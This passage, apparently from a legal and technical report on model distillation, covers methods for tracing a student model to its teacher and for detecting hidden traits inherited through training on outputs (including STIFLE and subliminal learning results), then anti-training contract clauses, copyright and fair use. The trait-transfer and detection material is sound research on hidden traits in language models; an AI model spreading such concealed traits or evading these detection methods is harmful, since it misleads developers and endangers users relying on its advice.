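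This method identified the correct teacher from four candidates for all 19 students in a controlled test. In a further test, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. Experiments on subliminal learning typically use thousands of examples to pass on a preference, so evidence that a teacher's outputs were used can appear with far fewer examples than we would expect a student to need to inherit a trait.

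The method does worse when nobody knows whether the true teacher is on the list. Rawat and colleagues detected distillation in 13 of the 19 students under that condition. When they removed the true teacher from the list and had not calibrated the test on that teacher's other students, they wrongly named another model as the teacher for 5 of the 19. In another test, they used only the teacher's final answers, without its reasoning, and identification failed completely. This is a serious limitation because many commercial services show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning.

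*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only text from the models. It replaces each word with its grammatical category, counts sequences of three to five categories, and checks whether the suspect model's counts are unusually close to those of one candidate teacher. The method correctly identified DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher behind all 12 public models that other groups had developed from R1's students. In controlled tests, it identified the teacher for 18 of 19 student models trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, the method produced no false matches in either group. These groups are small, though, and a method with a 10% false-match rate would still produce no errors on 19 models about one time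 in seven.

Jang and colleagues warn that such a match isn't conclusive. Accuracy falls sharply when the list of candidates includes close relatives of the true teacher. Later training can also hide an earlier source, so a negative result doesn't rule out a developer's model as the source.

### STIFLE and the search for an unknown trait

A fingerprint can identify a teacher without revealing what the student learned from it. In October 2026, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* introduced STIFLE, a method that looks for the inherited trait directly, even if the developer doesn't know what the trait is.

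STIFLE can't inspect a single dataset. B needs several, on different tasks, all written by one teacher that shares B's base model. B fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each dataset and records how the weights change. If the teacher's trait affects everything it writes, it should change the weights in much the same way each time, while the skills needed for summarising news and writing code should change them in different ways. A simple average would mostly reflect the skills, because their effects are larger. STIFLE therefore gives less weight to directions in which the changes vary between datasets:

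û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, S is the covariance matrix, which measures how the changes vary between datasets, and û is the estimated direction of the trait. B can push the model far along û and read its output, or remove that direction from the model's training.

The researchers tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B, with teachers that preferred particular animals. The ten tasks ranged from number sequences to news summaries, and the researchers estimated the direction for each task from the other nine. Removing that direction eliminated the student's preference with almost no loss of performance on the task. Pushing the model far along it made the animal appear in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is, so someone who didn't know which trait to expect could have noticed it.

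The main results show how well STIFLE worked on teachers known to have a trait. They don't include how often it raises false alarms or misses traits. A false-alarm rate would be especially useful, because the method always produces some direction, even for a harmless teacher, and a person then has to decide whether that direction represents a trait. The tests covered only animal preferences in one base model, and the researchers leave backdoors to future work.

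A clear STIFLE result would bring a claimant closer to proving causation than a watermark would, because it links training on A's outputs to a specific change in behaviour. But B could get that result only if its model shared a base model with A's and B knew which datasets A's model had written.

### Names, style and access logs

A model sometimes identifies itself as another company's model. If B's assistant says it is ChatGPT, B may have trained on ChatGPT's answers. B may have done so unintentionally if its crawler picked them up from the web, as DeepSeek says happened with its own pretraining data. The reply may also come from ChatGPT itself, if B's service secretly forwards requests to it.

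Similar style is also ambiguous evidence, because two models can write alike if they learned from the same public text or from a third model. Rawat and colleagues found that models trained on the outputs of OpenAI's o1 picked up its frequent use of unusual characters. Those models scored between 0.057 and 0.073 on the researchers' measure, but a version of Google's Gemma 3 with no expected connection to o1 scored 0.037, which was still statistically significant.

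The same team, which included an OpenAI employee, found o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview near the top of the list of possible teachers for DeepSeek's R1. They called their findings on such models preliminary. Even if o1's text reached R1, these results couldn't show whether DeepSeek collected it deliberately.

Access logs are stronger evidence, because they can show that an account linked to B sent particular prompts and received particular answers. However, B may have used the answers only to compare products or check a finished model. *Poster* (2026) proposes a method to help establish whether B trained on them. A takes the questions that B sent, and an auditor tests whether B's model shows signs of having learned from the reasoning of A's model on those questions. Logs could also help a claimant show that A's model was giving the bad advice at the time, which later tests may not reveal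 if A has since updated the model.

### What evidence each route leaves

When B queries A's service directly, A may have copies of the answers in its logs and B may have the same answers in its dataset. If the copies match and B's records show that the dataset went into training, B can hardly dispute that it trained on A's outputs. If B refuses to cooperate, A has only its logs and whatever it can learn by testing B's model. If B used false accounts, A also has to prove who was behind them.

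When B buys transcripts from a reseller, no single party has all the evidence. A can see the reseller's accounts but may not know who bought the conversations. The reseller knows its buyers, and B has the files and the invoice, but the files may be labeled with the wrong model. A watermark is particularly useful here because it stays in the text when the text is sold, but A still has to test for it.

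Scraped web pages leave the weakest evidence. B may have kept the pages and their addresses, but often neither B nor the website's operator knows which model wrote a post. A's logs can't show where a customer later published an answer. A's text is also likely to be a tiny share of the crawl, far below the 10% in the radioactivity results. Retraining without A's text would mean finding it and then repeating the pretraining run.

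When B runs A's openly released model on its own machines, A has no logs, and the outputs lack any watermark that A adds on its own servers. B's records may be the only direct proof that B used the model. But causation is easier to test on this route than on the others, because anyone can download the same upstream model, check it for the flaw and generate new answers. If B discloses its training method, outsiders can repeat the training and see whether the flaw appears. If the two models also share a base model, B can try STIFLE.

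### When several models contributed

If B trained on answers from both A and another company, C, both companies' watermark tests could come back positive because each watermark has its own key. A positive result for A therefore wouldn't rule out C. Jang and colleagues found something similar with Dream-7B, whose training data included answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its style moved closer to both teachers' and stayed closer after further training. That identifies two contributors but can't show how much each contributed to a harmful trait. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) describes a method that can partly identify how much a teacher contributed to a student's reasoning, but leaves for future work the question of which teacher supplied which ability.

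Tracing the source gets harder if C's model rewrote A's answers before B trained on them. Rawat and colleagues don't know whether their method would then identify A, C, a mixture or neither. The mistake about the medicines could remain after the rewriting even if every trace of A's style disappeared.

Mixed sources also undermine the retraining experiment. Suppose A's answers and C's answers both say that the medicines are safe together, and either set is enough to teach B's model the mistake. If B removes only one set and retrains, the bad advice remains, so neither company appears to have made a difference. B would have to remove both sets to see their effect, and with five possible sources there are 32 combinations to test.

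## Do contract terms that ban training on outputs work?

An anti-training clause forbids using a model's outputs to train competing models. These clauses are fairly strong against a customer that lied to get access, and very weak against a developer that got the outputs from someone else. It is uncertain whether they would hold up against a customer that opened an account in its own name, paid, and trained on the outputs, because American courts have disagreed about comparable promises.

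### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and *Europe Terms of Use* forbid individual users to develop competing models with OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI makes two exceptions for business customers, who reach the models through the API. They may train models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as they don't distribute or sell those models. They may also use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's models through OpenAI's service.

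Anthropic's ban is broader. Its *Usage Policy* forbids training any AI model on Claude's outputs without authorization, even one that doesn't compete with Claude. But on a help page, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, Anthropic tells customers they may train non-competing tools such as sentiment classifiers. The same page prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", although that is the normal way to train a sentiment classifier on Claude's answers. In a dispute, a customer would point to the permission, and courts often read ambiguous standard terms against the company that wrote them.

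According to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, Google prohibits using its Gemini API to develop competing models. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025 and found that the restrictions varied substantially in how strict and specific they were.

The licences for openly released weights are generally more permissive, though some attach conditions.

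| Terms | Version | Training on outputs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individual users | January 1, 2026 | Bans competing models |
| OpenAI, businesses | May 1, 2025 (replaced January 1, 2026) | Bans competing models, with the two exceptions above |
| Anthropic, all users | November 12, 2026 | Bans any model without authorization |
| Anthropic, individual users | October 8, 2025 | Bans competing products, including AI models |
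| Anthropic, businesses | June 17, 2025 | Bans competing models and helping others to train them |
| Google, Gemini API | In force in 2026 | Bans competing models |
| DeepSeek R1 weights | January 2025 | Allows it, under the MIT licence |
| Meta Llama 3.1 weights | July 23, 2024 | Allows it, but the name of a released student must begin with "Llama" |
| Google Gemma weights | February 2024 (original terms) | Allows it, but a released student carries Google's use restrictions |

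Meta's Llama 3 licence banned the use of outputs to improve other companies' language models. The Llama 3.1 licence replaced that ban with a naming rule, which has some value against contamination because it tells later users where a model came from. Google's original Gemma terms went further. They treated a model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma as a derivative model, and anyone who distributed it had to impose Google's list of prohibited uses on the next recipient. The list restricts how people use the model but doesn't require the new model's developer to check for flaws inherited from Gemma.

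### The argument that there is nothing to license

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that clauses banning training on outputs have little legal support. They start from the premise that copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights or outputs. A copyright licence works because the owner could otherwise forbid the copying. If A has no such right over its model's answers, B needs no licence from A, and A can't use one to impose conditions. They compare this to a dictionary publisher trying to control how readers use a word they looked up.

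A could still bring an ordinary contract claim, but Henderson and Lemley expect federal copyright law to displace many such claims. They think bans on competition are even weaker than bans on harmful uses. They also think it is good that such terms are weak, because private bans discourage honest research, restrict competition and create something like copyright where Congress gave none. In their view, legislatures should write the rules on harmful use, though they accept that developers would have fewer tools against misuse in the meantime.

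Their best practical evidence is that by 2025 developers had suspended accounts but none had sought damages or an injunction. In 2026, *License to Distill*, by the venture capital firm Variant, still discussed a distillation suit by Anthropic as a hypothetical, even though Anthropic had publicly accused three Chinese companies of distillation. Variant invests in companies that stand to gain if distillation is legal.

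However, the absence of lawsuits is weaker evidence than it looks. The most prominent alleged offenders are in China, where an American judgment is hard to collect. OpenAI's terms also send most disputes to private arbitration, so a claim for damages might never produce a public ruling. And suing would be awkward for AI companies, which are in court defending their own use of other people's text.

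Developer A can reasonably argue that it doesn't need to own its model's outputs to restrict their use by contract. A consultant can make a client promise not to pass advice to a rival, even though nobody owns the facts in that advice, because the client could have refused the terms and gone elsewhere. Similarly, A provides a service to developer B partly in exchange for B's promise not to train on the outputs. This argument works only if B made that promise and copyright law allows A to enforce it.

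### Who made the promise

A developer that creates an account and clicks "I agree" has very probably made a contract, but one that collects text without an account may not have. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California ruled against Meta because its terms did not bar logged-out scraping of public pages. The outputs of a commercial model are usually available only through an account, which helps the model's developer enforce its terms, but copies on public websites are available without one.

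Under the rule of privity, a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. If a reseller promises A not to resell access and then sells 50,000 transcripts to B, only the reseller has broken a promise. A's business terms may also forbid the reseller from helping others train competing models, as Anthropic's do, but this only gives A another claim against the reseller.

To hold B liable, A could show that the reseller was really acting for B, or that B knew about the contract and deliberately induced the reseller to break it, which American law calls interference with contract. The second claim requires evidence of what B knew, and an invoice for "conversation data" may not be enough. A can improve its position by requiring large customers to impose the same ban on their own customers, so that someone further down the chain has also made a promise. But each additional sale requires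 another contract, and a single careless or dishonest seller can leave later buyers without one.

### When copyright law displaces the contract

Contract claims arise under state law, so federal law can displace them, which is called preemption. Section 301 of the US Copyright Act preempts a state-law claim if it concerns the kind of material that copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to one of copyright's own, such as the right to forbid copying. Text is that kind of material even when nobody holds a copyright in it. A could therefore lose its contract claim even though the Act doesn't protect its outputs.

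Courts disagree about whether a promise not to reuse text is "equivalent" to copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a telephone directory on CD under a licence for non-commercial use and resold the listings online. The federal appeals court in Chicago assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but still enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, restrains only those who accept it. The facts are close to distillation, and the case is the strongest precedent for developers. But in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the appeals court in New York rejected a website's claim that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its song lyrics. The court considered the promise in those terms to be, in effect, a promise not to copy.

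*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) is a more direct threat to anti-training clauses, partly because it came from the federal court in San Francisco, where OpenAI's terms place disputes that go to court. Bright Data scraped posts from X and sold them. The court accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data but still dismissed the contract claim. It relied on conflict preemption, which displaces a state claim that would upset the balance Congress struck between protecting works and leaving them free to copy. X was using its standard terms to control the copying of posts that its users owned.

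OpenAI and Anthropic have a similar weakness, since both assign whatever rights they have in an output to the customer. They could answer that their own models produced the outputs, while X only hosted other people's writing. They could add that X's posts were public, while a customer gets a model's answers only by accepting the terms. Both differences are real, but it is hard to see why the first should matter if A has given away its rights in the answers.

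*Reddit v. Anthropic* gives some help to developers seeking to enforce these terms. Reddit sued in a California state court, accusing Anthropic of scraping its site in breach of its user agreement. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. In March 2026, as Variant recounts, the federal court held that the Copyright Act did not displace any of the claims for the purpose of choosing a court, and sent the case back to state court. Reddit's claim for unjust enrichment, meaning that Anthropic allegedly benefited unfairly, rested on bypassed safeguards and misrepresentations as well as copying.

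That decision was about which court should hear the case, so it doesn't establish that Reddit's terms are enforceable, let alone Anthropic's. Anthropic could still defend its own anti-training clause in a later case, but a distiller would cite the arguments Anthropic made against Reddit.

B could also challenge the clause under antitrust law. A company can usually refuse to deal with a rival, but selling to anyone who promises not to compete creates an agreement, and agreements that restrain trade get closer scrutiny. B would have to prove that the clause harms competition, which is difficult when B can buy similar outputs from several developers. B's argument is stronger if those developers all impose the same ban.

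California law governs OpenAI's terms for most customers, and it generally voids agreements that stop people from carrying on a lawful business. In *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), however, the California Supreme Court held that courts should weigh the benefits and harms of such restraints when the parties are businesses. OpenAI could argue that it would have less reason to invest in new models without the ban, and B could argue that the ban prevents new companies from catching up. An arbitrator could reasonably decide either way.

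### What a developer could win

Contract law normally compensates for a loss, so a developer that proves a breach must still show what it lost. A's obvious loss is the customers who left for B, but they may have left because B was cheaper, and most of the ability of B's model may come from other data. A might instead claim the fee it would have charged for permission to train. That claim is harder to make if A would never have sold that permission.

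The 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement limits damages unevenly. Neither side can normally recover lost profits from the other, unless the customer breaks the usage restrictions, including the anti-training clause. It also caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, unless the party at fault was grossly negligent or acted wilfully.

Suppose A uses this agreement and B paid $400 in that year for its 50,000 answers. If an ordinary mistake caused the flaws in the answers, A would owe B at most $400. If B knew of the ban and trained a rival model anyway, A would argue that the breach was wilful and that no cap applied. The same exception could help B if A had deliberately altered its outputs to damage a rival's model, or had known about the medicine flaw for months without warning anyone. OpenAI also excludes indirect losses, with the same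 exceptions.

An injunction would often be more useful to A than money. A court could easily order B to stop querying A's service. A would be asking for much more if it sought an order to delete the student model or stop selling it, because the model may contain years of B's own work. But only such an order would protect B's users from a flaw inherited from A's model.

A can still suspend B's account without going to court. Suspension is quick and cheap, and A doesn't have to prove that B trained on the outputs. But B keeps the answers it has already collected.

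### Why rules about access are easier to enforce

Developers' terms also contain rules on how customers access the service. Anthropic forbids customers to evade a ban with a new account, coordinate several accounts to avoid detection, or resell access without authorization. OpenAI requires accurate registration details and forbids customers to bypass limits on use.

A breach of these rules happens on A's own systems, where A keeps logs, and A doesn't have to show that the outputs entered a training set. Preemption is also a smaller danger, because a rule against lying about who you are doesn't control copying, and a distiller can hardly argue that competition requires false names. The strongest part of Anthropic's case against the Chinese companies is its accusation that they used fraudulent accounts.

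Damages are still a problem for access claims. In *Bright Data*, the only loss that X attributed to the breach came from the scraping and sale of data, so its claim failed even under the access terms. A would need to show losses from the deception itself, such as the cost of investigating the accounts. A customer that paid for every answer may have caused few such losses.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, draws the same distinction. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the Act by searching a database he was entitled to use, even though his purpose was improper. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account doesn't violate it by training on the answers. But in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company did violate the Act when it kept using Facebook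 after Facebook had told it to stop. Someone who returns under another name after A has banned them is in a similar position. A private claim usually also requires at least $5,000 of loss, and courts have divided over whether the cost of investigating and blocking an intruder is enough.

Trade secret law could also apply, since A keeps its weights and training methods secret. The law forbids acquiring a secret by improper means, including misrepresentation. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court accepted that using a bot to take a huge number of insurance quotes could be improper, even though each quote was public. But A would have difficulty identifying the secret that B took, because B saw only answers that A was selling. A would have to argue that enough of these answers amount to the secret methods behind them. Variant found no court that had accepted this argument. If B acquired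 the answers honestly, trade secret law generally allows it to study them and work out how the model behaves.

Developers' strongest claims are therefore against those who disguise themselves, but many of them are beyond the practical reach of American courts. This helps explain why developers have also asked for export controls.

### Forbidding the use and disclaiming the result

The contracts that forbid B to train on A's outputs also disclaim responsibility for the quality of those outputs. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examines the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as of November 6, 2025. All six disclaimed any assurance of quality to both paying and free users, and made users solely responsible for whether outputs met the provider's rules. Pandit and colleagues argue that the terms are probably unfair under EU consumer law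 because users can't inspect or control the model, but that argument is little help to B, which is a business.

Business customers face much the same terms. OpenAI makes them solely responsible for checking whether an output is accurate and suitable for their purpose. They must also compensate OpenAI for third-party claims that arise from their content or from use that breaks the agreement. If the patient in hospital sued A, and A had these terms with B, A could try to make B pay.

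These companies do accept one kind of responsibility for outputs. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the company compensates API customers, with some exceptions, if someone sues them for intellectual property infringement over an output. A developer that trained on A's outputs with permission could therefore be protected if a novelist sued for infringement over an answer, but not if someone followed an answer and was poisoned.

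A developer can consistently forbid a use and deny liability for its consequences, just as a seller of industrial alcohol can tell customers not to drink it and deny liability to those who do. But the alcohol's danger is obvious, and a hidden trait in a set of ordinary answers may not be. A's position is also less attractive when B trained a classifier that A's terms permitted, because A took B's money for an allowed use and still left B to find flaws that may be undetectable in the text.

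Privity limits these disclaimers just as it limits the bans. A user who never dealt with A has not agreed to A's liability cap or arbitration clause, and B hasn't either if it bought transcripts from a reseller or found the answers on a forum. B would need a legal basis other than contract to sue A, but A couldn't defeat that claim by pointing to terms B never accepted.

### The terms applied to the four routes

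If developer B queries developer A's service directly, A can invoke both the training ban and the access rules, and B has accepted A's disclaimers. B has a plausible preemption defence against the training ban if it opens its account honestly, but using false details strengthens A's claim and weakens any complaint B makes about bad answers.

When B buys transcripts, A's clearest claim is against the reseller, which is often anonymous or abroad. B may also have a claim against the reseller if their contract promised accurate data or named the wrong model. A careful buyer would ask for warranties of the data's origin and the reseller's right to sell it, and for compensation if either proved false. These promises are worth little if the reseller has no assets.

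A's terms do almost nothing to stop B from training on A's outputs that it scrapes from the open web. B never agreed to those terms, and the customer who posted the outputs may have been free to publish them. The website's own terms might forbid scraping, but then the claim belongs to the website. Reddit has made such a claim against Anthropic.

If A releases its weights under the MIT licence, B has permission to train, and A disclaims warranties and receives nothing in return. Conditions like Gemma's are stricter in their wording, but Henderson and Lemley's objection applies once the weights or outputs reach someone who never accepted the licence. A would then need a property right to enforce the conditions, and it may not have one.

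### Does a ban protect alignment or the seller's market?

Anthropic gives both reasons for its ban. It argues that models trained on Claude's outputs lack Claude's safety measures and that it can't monitor their use. It also objects to customers building direct competitors at its expense. The safety reason has some substance. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review medical advice from Claude before it reaches a patient. If B built its assistant on Claude, that requirement would protect the user who asked about the two medicines. If B instead trained its own model on Claude's answers, the requirement wouldn't apply, because the advice would no longer come from Claude.

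The exceptions fit the commercial reason much better. OpenAI bans using its outputs to train models that compete with it, and the business exception covers models that classify data and stay in-house. A hospital could train a bad triage classifier for its own use without breaking the ban, but a rival could not release a chatbot trained on OpenAI's outputs, even after testing it thoroughly. The bans also exempt fine-tuning through the provider's own service. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, for example, allow it when the customer trains solely for use within that service. OpenAI's exception expressly allows its outputs to be used for such fine-tuning, which can train a model on the outputs of a copy of itself. In the experiments on subliminal learning, hidden traits passed most easily between copies of the same model.

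A ban can also push developers towards worse choices. B can obey A's terms by training on an open model's outputs instead, which may be no safer. If B ignores the terms, it has a reason to hide where its data came from. It is then unlikely to tell A that the medicine answers are wrong, or to warn other developers that trained on them, even though B may be the first to notice the flaw.

Safety researchers face the same restrictions but have fewer lawyers to help them. Muir and colleagues identified particular difficulties for security research, computational social science and psychological studies. A researcher who wants to know whether Claude's traits pass to an open model has to train that model on Claude's outputs, which Anthropic's policy forbids without authorization. Anthropic can give permission, but it would then be deciding who may look for defects in its own product. A standing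 exemption for research models that aren't sold would remove that conflict of interest with little harm to Anthropic's business. For commercial models, Anthropic could make permission depend on safety tests and a duty to report inherited flaws. This would tie the ban to alignment far more closely than a test of whether the model competes with Claude.

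## Does copyright control the use of model outputs for training?

In the United States, copyright gives an upstream developer almost no control over who trains on its model's outputs, because text written purely by a machine generally has no copyright. This matters most when the developer training on the outputs never agreed to a contract with the upstream developer, since copyright binds even those who have agreed to nothing. If developer A held a copyright in its model's answers, A could enforce it even against a developer B that bought the answers from a reseller or scraped them from a forum. B could still argue that its copying was fair use, though how that defence applies to AI training is unsettled.

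### Text without a human author

The leading American case concerns a picture made by the Creativity Machine, an image generator built by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler. Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied but One Thing Is Cert-ain* recounts that Thaler's copyright application described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine" and listed the machine as its sole author. The US Copyright Office refused to register it, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal because the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, without comment, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up the question in a later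 case.

Thaler's application was easy to refuse because it claimed no human contribution. A user who writes a detailed prompt has a better argument. But in January 2025, in the copyrightability part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't make the user an author, because they don't give the user enough control over the resulting text or image. The office had already refused to register a picture by Jason Allen, who said he had used at least 624 prompts to make it. The report doesn't bind the courts, and Allen has sued over the refusal.

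The case for copyright is weaker for the answers in a distillation dataset than for Allen's picture. B may have used a script to write its prompts, and A's engineers built the model but chose none of the words in its answers. If neither B nor A's engineers count as authors, copyright law lets anyone copy all 50,000 answers.

When a person edits model outputs, copyright can cover only what that person contributes. If a pharmacist rewrites 2,000 of 50,000 answers, the new wording can have a copyright, but the other 48,000 answers remain free to copy. A person who used judgement to pick those 50,000 answers from a million might also own a copyright in the selection, though B could avoid it by making a different selection. A selection made by an automatic filter wouldn't be protected. Correcting a dangerous dose wouldn't be protected either, even if it were the most valuable edit in the set,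 because the right dose is a fact and copyright doesn't protect facts.

Other people may have rights in the dataset even if A has none. Transcripts from a reseller include prompts that customers wrote, and copyright can protect a long, original prompt. A customer whose conversations the reseller sold could have a better copyright claim against B than A does. If A's model reproduces a page of a novel, the novelist's copyright still covers that page.

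### Britain and China

British law protects some text that has no human author. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made the arrangements necessary to create a computer-generated work as its author, and the copyright lasts 50 years. It is less clear who that would be for a chatbot's answer. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), the High Court decided that a video game's designer, not the player, was the author of its images. That reasoning favours A over the customer, although a prompt usually contributes more to an answer than pressing a button does to a game. Being the author might still be of little use to A, since OpenAI and Anthropic both assign their rights in outputs to the customer. The rule may also not last, because the British government began consulting on abolishing it in December 2024.

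Chinese courts have protected AI-generated works when they found enough human choice behind them. In 2019 a court in Shenzhen protected a financial article written by Tencent's Dreamwriter software, citing the choices Tencent's staff had made about data and templates. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised a user as the author of an image from Stable Diffusion because he had chosen and refined the prompts and settings. This approach could help a distiller more than the company whose model it copied. A Chinese developer that carefully designed its prompts to Claude might claim to be the author of Claude's answers, but that claim would be hard to sustain if a script had generated the prompts in bulk.

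### Are a model's weights protected?

Henderson and Lemley's argument against anti-training clauses assumed that copyright probably doesn't protect weights either. Engineers choose a model's design, data and training settings, but an optimisation program sets the weights. The engineers' choices also serve a function, and copyright excludes systems and methods. Copyright does protect software, which is also functional, and a developer could cite that in reply, but unlike weights, source code is written line by line by people.

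Even a valid copyright in A's weights wouldn't stop B from distilling A's model from its outputs, because B never copies the weights. The copyright would matter if B downloaded A's open model and fine-tuned it, but open licences usually permit that.

Courts have also disagreed about whether a model contains copies of the text or images it trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. If copyright protected A's outputs, the answer could determine whether a court could order B to destroy its model or only its training files.

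### What fair use would allow

Fair use permits some copying of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. Courts weigh four factors together, with no fixed formula. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) lists them as the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market. A use is "transformative" if it has a new purpose or character instead of merely replacing the original. The more transformative the use, the less its commercial motive counts against it.

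Two federal judges in California applied these factors to language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge ruled that training on books was highly transformative and a fair use, but that Anthropic's library of pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion (Contreras, 2026). In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge also found the training transformative, but thought that training without permission would usually be unlawful because a model can flood the market with competing works. Meta won only because the plaintiffs had presented little evidence of that harm.

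On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court decided *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the first case at that level to consider AI training and fair use. Ross Intelligence, a startup, was building a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. After Thomson Reuters refused to license its content, Ross bought training material from a contractor, LegalEase. The material included roughly 25,000 memos that paired legal questions with answers from court decisions, according to Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor*. LegalEase had based the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write. A district court found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

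The Third Circuit affirmed that ruling. According to Justia's digest of the court's decisions, *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026), the court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's copying was not fair use. Ross's purpose was highly commercial and barely transformative, it copied a substantial amount, and the copying harmed the headnotes' value and their potential markets.

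The court said little that directly governs chatbots. Ross's tool found existing judicial opinions and wrote nothing new. The judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*) and stressed that it was not about generative AI. Still, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected litigants to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of a rights-holders' group.

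*Ross* would be a useful precedent for A if A's outputs were protected. Ross, like B, used a rival's material to build a competing product, and it lost even though it had bought the material from a contractor. B would argue that its case is closer to *Bartz* because its model writes new text. The market factor would then be hard to predict. B's assistant may take A's customers, but copyright law covers only customers lost to a substitute for the protected wording, and B's model may give the same advice in different words. That defence is weaker for a student model than for most models, because distillation trains it to imitate the teacher's answers.

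Short factual answers would be hard to protect in any case. Under the merger doctrine, copyright doesn't cover wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea, as with a warning that two medicines are dangerous together. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the Third Circuit got this doctrine wrong. Copyright also requires a human author, so if a Westlaw editor and a chatbot independently wrote the same headnote, only the editor's version could be copyrighted.

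### The charge of inconsistency

On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department told the court in *The New York Times*' case against OpenAI that training language models on copyrighted text is fair use. Eight days later, American security agencies condemned Chinese companies for training on American models' outputs. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argues that the US government can't consistently hold both positions.

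The reasoning in the department's filing strengthens this charge. The department notes that Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked, and argues that she owed him nothing for the books she later wrote. A distiller could make the same argument about its student model. The department also maintains that competition from a model's outputs is a copyright harm only if those outputs closely resemble the protected work. It warns that licensing fees would leave the market to the largest technology companies, and a small developer would say the same about a ban on distillation. On copyright alone, the distiller is in a better position than OpenAI, because the newspaper's articles are protected and a chatbot's answers generally aren't.

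The best reply is that learning from text is different from getting it by deception. The U.S. Department of Justice limited its argument to the training stage and acknowledged that acquiring the text might raise separate questions. In *Bartz*, the court similarly distinguished training on books from pirating them. Someone can therefore accept training on Claude's answers and still object to collecting them through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

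This reply is sound, but it covers only some of developers' complaints. It gives A no grounds to object when a rival scrapes published answers. If a rival pays for an account in its own name, A must rely on a contract claim, which federal copyright law may preempt. The reply also applies to American developers, some of which trained on pirated books. The government's two positions are easier to reconcile as industrial policy, since both favour American AI companies and the filing repeatedly cites national security.

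The filing is also only an argument to a court. Ross cited it to the Third Circuit, and Thomson Reuters responded that it didn't support Ross, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The Third Circuit then ruled against Ross. Within the government, the Copyright Office had taken a view closer to *Kadrey* in a May 2025 report, which the department urged the court not to follow.

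### The "AI Ouroboros" proposal

In an ordinary copyright case, an author shows that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, argue that training on other models' outputs could make this proof impossible. Suppose developer A trains its model on a pirated novel and filters out any answers that resemble it. Developer B then trains a model on the remaining answers. B's model may have benefited from the novel, but the novelist has no matching passage to show a court. Mukherjee and Chang call this copyright laundering.

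The proposed solution adapts a rule of criminal procedure, "fruit of the poisonous tree", under which courts exclude evidence that police found through an illegal search. It would apply only after a court had found A's training unlawful, either because A obtained the works illegally or because training on them wasn't fair use. Courts would then presume that any model "principally derived" from A's outputs or distilled weights was also tainted. A model could qualify if much of its training data came from A, or if a smaller amount gave it a core ability.

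B could rebut the presumption by proving that its model had an independent and lawful origin. It could also rebuild the model or verifiably remove what the model had learned from A's. Otherwise, the novelist could sue over B's commercial use of the model without pointing to any similar text.

Mukherjee and Chang have a good reason for shifting the burden, since B has its training records and the novelist doesn't. But someone must first show that B's model derives from A's, and the tracing methods described earlier are not reliable enough to show this on their own. Rawat and colleagues' test, for example, sometimes named the wrong model when the true teacher wasn't among the candidates. If a court accepted such a match, B would have to prove that its model did not come from A's, which is hard to do for a large web crawl because nobody knows which models wrote which pages.

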